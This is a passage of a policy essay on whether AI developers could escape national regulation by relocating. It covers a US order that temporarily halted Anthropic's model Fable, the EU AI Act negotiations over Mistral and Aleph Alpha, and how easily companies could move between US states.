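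Moving Fable to a server in Vienna would not have kept it running, because Lutnick's letter also required a licence for re-exports and for transfers within a foreign country. To keep it running there, Anthropic would have had to become a European company with European chips and its own copy of the weights, and the United States could obstruct every part of that. Pröll's letter is evidence that governments would compete to receive a departing developer, but not that a developer could leave. Two days after Reuters reported the letter, Anthropic announced closer cooperation with Washington.

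### Whether fear of losing companies deters regulation

A government that hosts developers has more control over them but also more to lose by using it. In November 2023, for example, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both governments wanted those companies to grow. The final Act kept binding duties, but the dispute shows that even a modest-sized national developer can make its home government more lenient.

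If Redwood is right, the United States has less reason to worry about companies leaving. Its main fear is falling behind China. Redwood notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance a national security imperative. Export controls on departing companies would not stop Chinese developers from gaining ground.

The June order shows that this fear does not stop an administration that believes it faces an immediate danger. Lutnick shut down the best model of Anthropic, a leading American developer that had just filed confidentially to go public. He reversed the order after 18 days, and his department's spokesman said the aim had been to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Eighteen days is too short to show whether the government would accept the consequences of a mandate lasting years. The administration was already feuding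 with Anthropic, and some observers saw the order as a punishment, so it might have treated another company differently.

A harsh home government could also lose people and investment even if no company moved its headquarters. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would send Chinese-born researchers home from American laboratories and make investors doubt that the laboratories were a safe investment. Export controls would do little to prevent either loss, and both could continue for years before anyone could measure them.

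American states are more vulnerable to relocation than the federal government is, because they have no power to stop a company from leaving. A developer that dislikes California's law could move its headquarters to Texas without exporting anything, and the federal government would have no reason to object.
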